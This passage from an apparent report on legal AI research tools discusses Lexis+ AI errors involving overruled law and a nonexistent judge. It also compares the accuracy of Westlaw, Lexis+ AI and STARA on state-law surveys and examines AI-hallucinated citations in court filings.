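One of the errors involved outdated law, a problem that laboratory tests of retrieval with missing or irrelevant passages do not capture. In answering a question about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a real later case that has not been overturned but contains an outdated description of *Casey*. Adding the 2022 decision to the index does not remove older opinions that state the previous rule, and those opinions may match the question's wording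 just as well. The retriever needs to account for which rulings have been replaced, as well as which texts are similar to the question.

Another question was about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed. Lexis+ AI returned a real case by a different judge. The link to the case worked, so a lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

Some of the questions were deliberately chosen to test known weak points of language models, so the error rates don't estimate how often a working lawyer gets a bad answer.

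### A newer audit of state-law surveys

A later Stanford study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), tested tools on a different task, finding which of the 50 states have a particular law. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, with answers from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile by hand. It compared the survey features of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI with STARA, a research tool that some of the study's researchers had helped build.

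| System | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | Existing laws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary RAG system in an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answers | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools had similar accuracy but made opposite errors. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws in the official survey, while Westlaw AI found most of them but also reported many that the survey did not list. A lawyer could catch Westlaw's errors by reading the laws it cites, but would have to repeat the search to catch Lexis's.

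STARA searches more thoroughly than ordinary RAG. It splits a state's code into provisions and attaches the definitions, cross-references and parent sections that each provision depends on. A language model then evaluates every provision that passes a keyword filter. The filter saves computation, but it can exclude relevant laws.

The last row of the table accounts for errors in the official survey. STARA reported programmes for self-employed people in five states that the government's lawyers had left out, and the researchers confirmed that the legal provisions existed. They then checked STARA's other apparent errors and raised its score by 9 points. They did not check the commercial tools' errors because there were too many. If a fifth of Westlaw's 596 "yes" answers marked as false were also correct, its accuracy would be about 65% instead of 58%. Westlaw also accepted only 300 characters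 per question, so the researchers had to cut background information that Lexis+ AI received in full. STARA's lead over Westlaw is probably real, but smaller than the last row shows.

Companies can also influence the evidence by choosing whether to take part in a test. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI found that three legal tools and ChatGPT did at least as well as lawyers on legal research, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Unlike the Stanford audits, this study compared AI with humans, but the market leaders did not take part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* (2025). The AI products' average scores were within 4 points of one another, so specialised legal tools had only a small advantage over ChatGPT.

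These results can't be combined into a trend because the tasks and products differ. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal AI research generally. Studies appear slowly, and each describes particular tools that may have changed by publication.

### Errors that reach a court

Bar associations and the makers of legal AI tools expect lawyers to verify the tools' output, so lawyers are the last check before an error reaches a judge, but they don't always do it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

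These figures show that the errors cause harm, since each such filing takes up a court's time and can lead to sanctions for the person who submitted it. They can't show whether the tools are getting better or worse, because the tracker counts only errors that someone noticed and there is no matching count of filings prepared with AI. If lawyers used AI three times as often and its error rate halved, the number of bad filings would still rise by half. Many of the cases involve general chatbots instead of legal research products, and Afane and colleagues attribute most of the incidents reported by the time of their study to consumer chatbots.

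Retrieval can also make citations harder for lawyers to check. A lawyer can catch a case invented by a chatbot by looking it up. But when a research tool cites a real case for a claim the case doesn't support, the lawyer has to read the case, and may also need to find out whether a later court has overruled it.
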